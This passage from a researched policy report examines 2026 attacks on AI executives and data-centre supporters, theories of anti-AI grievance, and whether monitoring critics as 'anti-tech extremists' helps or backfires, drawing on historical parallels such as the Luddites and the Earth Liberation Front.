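The lawsuits may push companies to report more users. A company that fails to report a user before a massacre faces dozens of claims, while a novelist who receives a mistaken police visit will rarely sue. OpenAI could respond by reporting anything it might later have to explain, just as British teachers may have become quicker to refer pupils to Prevent after the Southport attack.

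OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a weapon or a plan, how many were mistakes, and how many known attackers OpenAI had flagged but not reported.

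## Violence against the AI industry and the official response

In April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a man who feared that AI would wipe out humanity allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Four days earlier, someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, a large computing site of the kind AI depends on. Some American officials now call such violence "anti-tech extremism".

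The reported grievances are all about AI itself, the people who own it and the data centres, not filters, identity checks or account bans. The man accused of attacking Altman had joined a group that wants AI development paused, so he probably thought the limits on AI were too weak. These attacks are therefore not evidence that preventing misuse creates attackers. The official response to them is still relevant, because treating a whole cause as a security threat could also create more attackers.

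### The attacks and the charges

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April, 13 bullets hit the home of councillor Ron Gibson. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, he had backed a project in his district that residents were protesting. *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), from the Soufan Center, a security research group, counts the shooting as anti-AI violence. That is reasonable given the note, but the note does not show whether the gunman had any connection to the residents' campaign.

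The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is much better documented. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) describes video of him throwing a lit petrol bomb at Altman's property in San Francisco at 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. The bomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

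He was also carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written. The first part, "Your Last Warning", said he had killed or tried to kill Altman and listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. The second part discussed human extinction, and the third was a letter for Altman to read if he survived. The video and the document are strong evidence, but Villalobos only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

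Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes petrol bombs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that he is presumed innocent. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, and one of attempted arson, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

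Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026), while the judge considered him a danger to the public. Ward told the court that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis (Associated Press, 2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking that at the time (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If Ward is right, Moreno-Gama's fear of AI may better explain why he chose Altman than why he became violent.

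Police also wondered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Other incidents are harder to classify. Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two people over a shot allegedly fired towards Altman's property. The suspected offence, negligent discharge of a gun, implies no political motive. In June the authorities foiled a plot against a UFC martial arts event at the White House. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, opposition to AI data centres was one of the motives. People with several motives might have planned an attack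 without this one.

The most destructive fire of that spring probably doesn't belong on the list. A worker allegedly burned down a warehouse in Ontario, California, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. He complained about his pay and never mentioned AI. A researcher could call the fire AI-related because warehouse jobs are exposed to automation, but that would attribute to the suspect a grievance he did not express.

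There have been so few incidents that one decision about whether to include a case can change the count substantially, and a rising total may partly reflect more attention to the subject. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, examines the record of anti-AI violence and how and why earlier terrorist causes emerged. For now, the history of those earlier causes is probably a better guide than any trend within 2026.

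### Sympathy for the attackers

The Soufan Center's survey of social media found anger at job losses, electricity bills, the concentration of wealth, and officials who seemed not to care. A small but growing number of comments were violent, and sabotage of data centres was the most common threat. After the attack on Altman, some people posted support for the attacker, though far fewer than after the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

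The reaction to Thompson's death shows that many more people may sympathize with an attack than would commit one. In an Emerson College poll taken a week later, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. That would be millions of young Americans, hardly any of whom have attacked an executive.

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a recent study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. As in the surveys of Muslims' trust in the police, cause and effect are unclear, because people who already think the political system is rigged may be both more afraid of AI and more tolerant of violence.

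GNET distinguishes extremists whose main goal is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those who already had another cause and then became hostile to technology. Better regulation of AI might satisfy someone whose only complaint is AI, but it would do little to satisfy a fascist or an anarchist who has found a new target.

### A theory of AI and grievance

Terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose argument The Soufan Center summarises, offers the fullest theory of where such violence could come from. He thinks his colleagues have focused on how terrorists might use AI and neglected how AI might give people reasons for violence. He sorts those reasons into three domains. The last column of the table matches them with the incidents of 2026.

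| Domain | Examples of grievances | Closest incident |
|---|---|---|
| Economic order | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, the local costs of data centres | Shots at Gibson's home |
| State and institutional power | Weak regulation, AI surveillance and warfare, fear of human extinction | Firebomb at Altman's home |
| Social and personal life | Loneliness, lost identity, a relative harmed by a chatbot | None |

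Two further ideas connect the domains. The first is an "accountability gap". Suppose an automated system rejects a disabled man's claim for benefits, using rules that engineers wrote months earlier without knowing he existed. This harms him seriously, but he cannot find anyone who decided to do it. Veilleux-Lepage expects his anger to turn towards whoever or whatever represents the system, such as an executive, a councillor or a building. The second idea is that AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, so people may conclude that no peaceful remedy is available.

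This theoretical framework is based on historical comparisons and a few recent cases, and includes no empirical test. Hundreds of millions of people share the grievances it describes, but only a handful are accused of acting on them. Veilleux-Lepage answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but far from sufficient. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory cannot predict how many attackers a given amount of grievance will produce.

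The April attacks are weak evidence for the accountability gap. Gibson had supported a particular project and Altman runs OpenAI, so both had real responsibility for what their attackers apparently opposed. Ordinary anger at a decision-maker explains the choice of targets just as well. An attack on someone who merely symbolised AI, by a person who had tried and failed to find out who was responsible for a specific harm, would be better evidence.

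Veilleux-Lepage also expects displacement: as executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to researchers, local politicians or the substations that supply data centres. The Soufan Center thinks its monitoring already supports this, because some of the most threatening language concerns local decisions. But the Indianapolis shooting came before the San Francisco firebombing that targeted Altman, so security measures taken after the firebombing cannot have caused the shooting. Even then, though, executives had much better protection than councillors. SpaceX paid Elon Musk's security firm $4 million last year, double the figure two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*.

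### Whether treating opposition as a threat makes it worse

Veilleux-Lepage mainly warns that officials could speed up the violence they fear. If they treat criticism of AI as a sign of extremism, critics will have more reason to believe that peaceful routes are closed, and he considers that belief the most consistent precondition for turning to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told The Guardian that he expects people to act for themselves when the authorities fail to regulate.

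Those routes seem open to opponents of data centres. The research firm Data Center Watch counted hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 states by the end of 2025, and $98 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed in about three months of that year. People who can stop a data centre at a planning meeting have little reason to turn to violence. Someone who expects AI to end the human race soon is in a different position, because a local victory would not remove that danger.

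The best historical support for the warning comes from campaigns against nuclear power. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared several countries and found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical movements. In 1977, at a protest against the Superphénix reactor in France, police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100, and some activists later turned to sabotage. But governments may have been harshest where the opposition was already most militant, as with internment in Northern Ireland. Police violence against a crowd is also a much greater provocation than an entry in an intelligence file.

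The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811, have become the standard precedent for violence against technology. The government immediately sent in thousands of troops and hanged convicted men, and machine-breaking declined soon afterwards. Some historians argue that such violence faded as governments introduced labour protections and welfare, but those reforms took decades. The Luddites are therefore at least as good an example of repression working as of reform working, though few people would now accept such harsh methods.

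Addressing people's complaints may not be enough either, because false grievances can also lead to violence, and reform cannot remove a harm that does not exist. In 2020, attackers destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain after rumours spread that 5G signals were linked to COVID-19.

AI companies could easily change how they talk about AI. Experts quoted by Combs think that describing it as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Executives who predict mass unemployment or extinction may be giving an honest warning that the public has an interest in hearing, but they could give it without adding that nobody can stop AI.

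### Files on "anti-tech extremism"

WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on hostility to technology from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label*, which summarises the coverage, says the reports use the term "anti-tech extremism". The main concern it raises is whether agencies can distinguish violent plotters from protesters, angry workers and campaigners against surveillance.

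After Moreno-Gama's arrest, Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for the district, publicly took a narrower approach. He said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Under that test, the label depends on what one person did and why. A category such as "anti-tech extremism" is easier to apply too broadly, because it starts from beliefs that many peaceful people partly share.

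Companies are also watching for threats. Major AI firms are hiring specialists in national security and counterterrorism, according to AlterNet, and Cybernews reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had a system for tracking activists. A company has a duty to protect its staff, and it may learn of a threat before the police do. But its activist critics may also be campaigning for regulation or against permission for its data centres, and the company could use its security files in those disputes. The people in the files may never know they exist or have a chance to correct them.

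### The case for monitoring critics, and its limits

Moreno-Gama's case is the best argument for some monitoring. According to the Soufan Center, he left a long trail online, moving from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and finally to praise for martyrdom. He posted regularly on the chat server of the group that wants a pause. An analyst who had followed those posts might have noticed the change before he travelled to California.

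But that analyst would mostly have read opinions that many law-abiding people hold. The warning that AI could cause human extinction also appears in academic papers and in statements by the heads of AI companies. Villalobos's affidavit describes no threat by Moreno-Gama before the day of the attack, although it did not have to include everything the FBI knew. His praise for martyrdom was a better warning sign than his views on AI, and it would have been just as worrying in support of any other cause.

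The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and steps towards an attack, and not to treat opposition to AI alone as enough evidence of a threat. It also warns against dismissing every hostile comment as empty talk.

The break-even formula shows why the narrower approach is safer. Suppose a million people actively oppose AI, five of them are willing to attack, and monitoring the whole movement lets the police stop two of the five. About three new attackers would cancel that 40% cut, so the benefit would disappear if just one in 300,000 of the people monitored turned violent. If investigators could achieve the same cut by looking closely at 200 people who had named a target or scouted a building, one in 60 of them would have to turn violent to cancel it.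 These figures are invented, and a focused search would miss an attacker who gave no such sign, but it would have to miss a great many before monitoring the whole movement became the better choice.

Broad surveillance could also mean the police get fewer tips from within the movement. The group that Moreno-Gama had joined and many other organisations critical of AI publicly distanced themselves from the attack. They have a strong interest in stopping violence, since one murder could discredit the whole cause. Researchers cited by AlterNet warn more generally that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could backfire.

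Some protection requires no monitoring. Councils could remove members' home addresses from public websites, and police could guard officials' homes for a few weeks after a contentious vote. These measures make attacks harder without treating opponents of a data centre as suspects. A determined attacker could still choose someone else, but local politicians have so little security that even modest protection could help.

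### The crackdown on radical environmentalists

The United States has already treated one movement hostile to technology as a terrorist threat. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of environmental saboteurs, carried out 239 significant arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010. It first targeted logging and other resource industries, and later also attacked university plots of genetically modified crops. The FBI counted more than 600 criminal acts by the group between 1996 and 2002, which caused over $43 million in damage.

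From 2004 to 2008 the FBI pursued the saboteurs in an investigation called Operation Backfire. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* credits this operation and the wider crackdown after 11 September 2001 with greatly reducing radical environmentalism in the United States. If that is right, federal pressure did not produce enough new saboteurs to replace the ones it removed or discouraged.

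But HSToday also places the movement's peak in the 1990s, years before Operation Backfire began, so some of the decline may have preceded the operation. The September 11 attacks probably also made sabotage less attractive to people who wanted public sympathy. A fall in arson after 2004 could therefore have several causes, which HSToday does not separate.

The operation was also narrower than the campaign around it. Investigators were looking for people who had set particular fires, so the millions of Americans who cared about forests had no reason to fear arrest. Its success against arsonists does not show that keeping files on peaceful environmentalists prevented anything. The closest equivalent today would be prosecuting whoever shot at Gibson's house, and hardly anyone in the movement against data centres would see that as an attack on their cause.

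According to HSToday, a new generation of radicals has slowly emerged since the early 2010s. Resentment of the earlier prosecutions may have contributed, but the gap of several years makes a direct reaction less likely. Worsening climate change also gave young activists a new reason to be angry. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the newcomers had friends among the people the FBI investigated, or were too young to remember the investigation.
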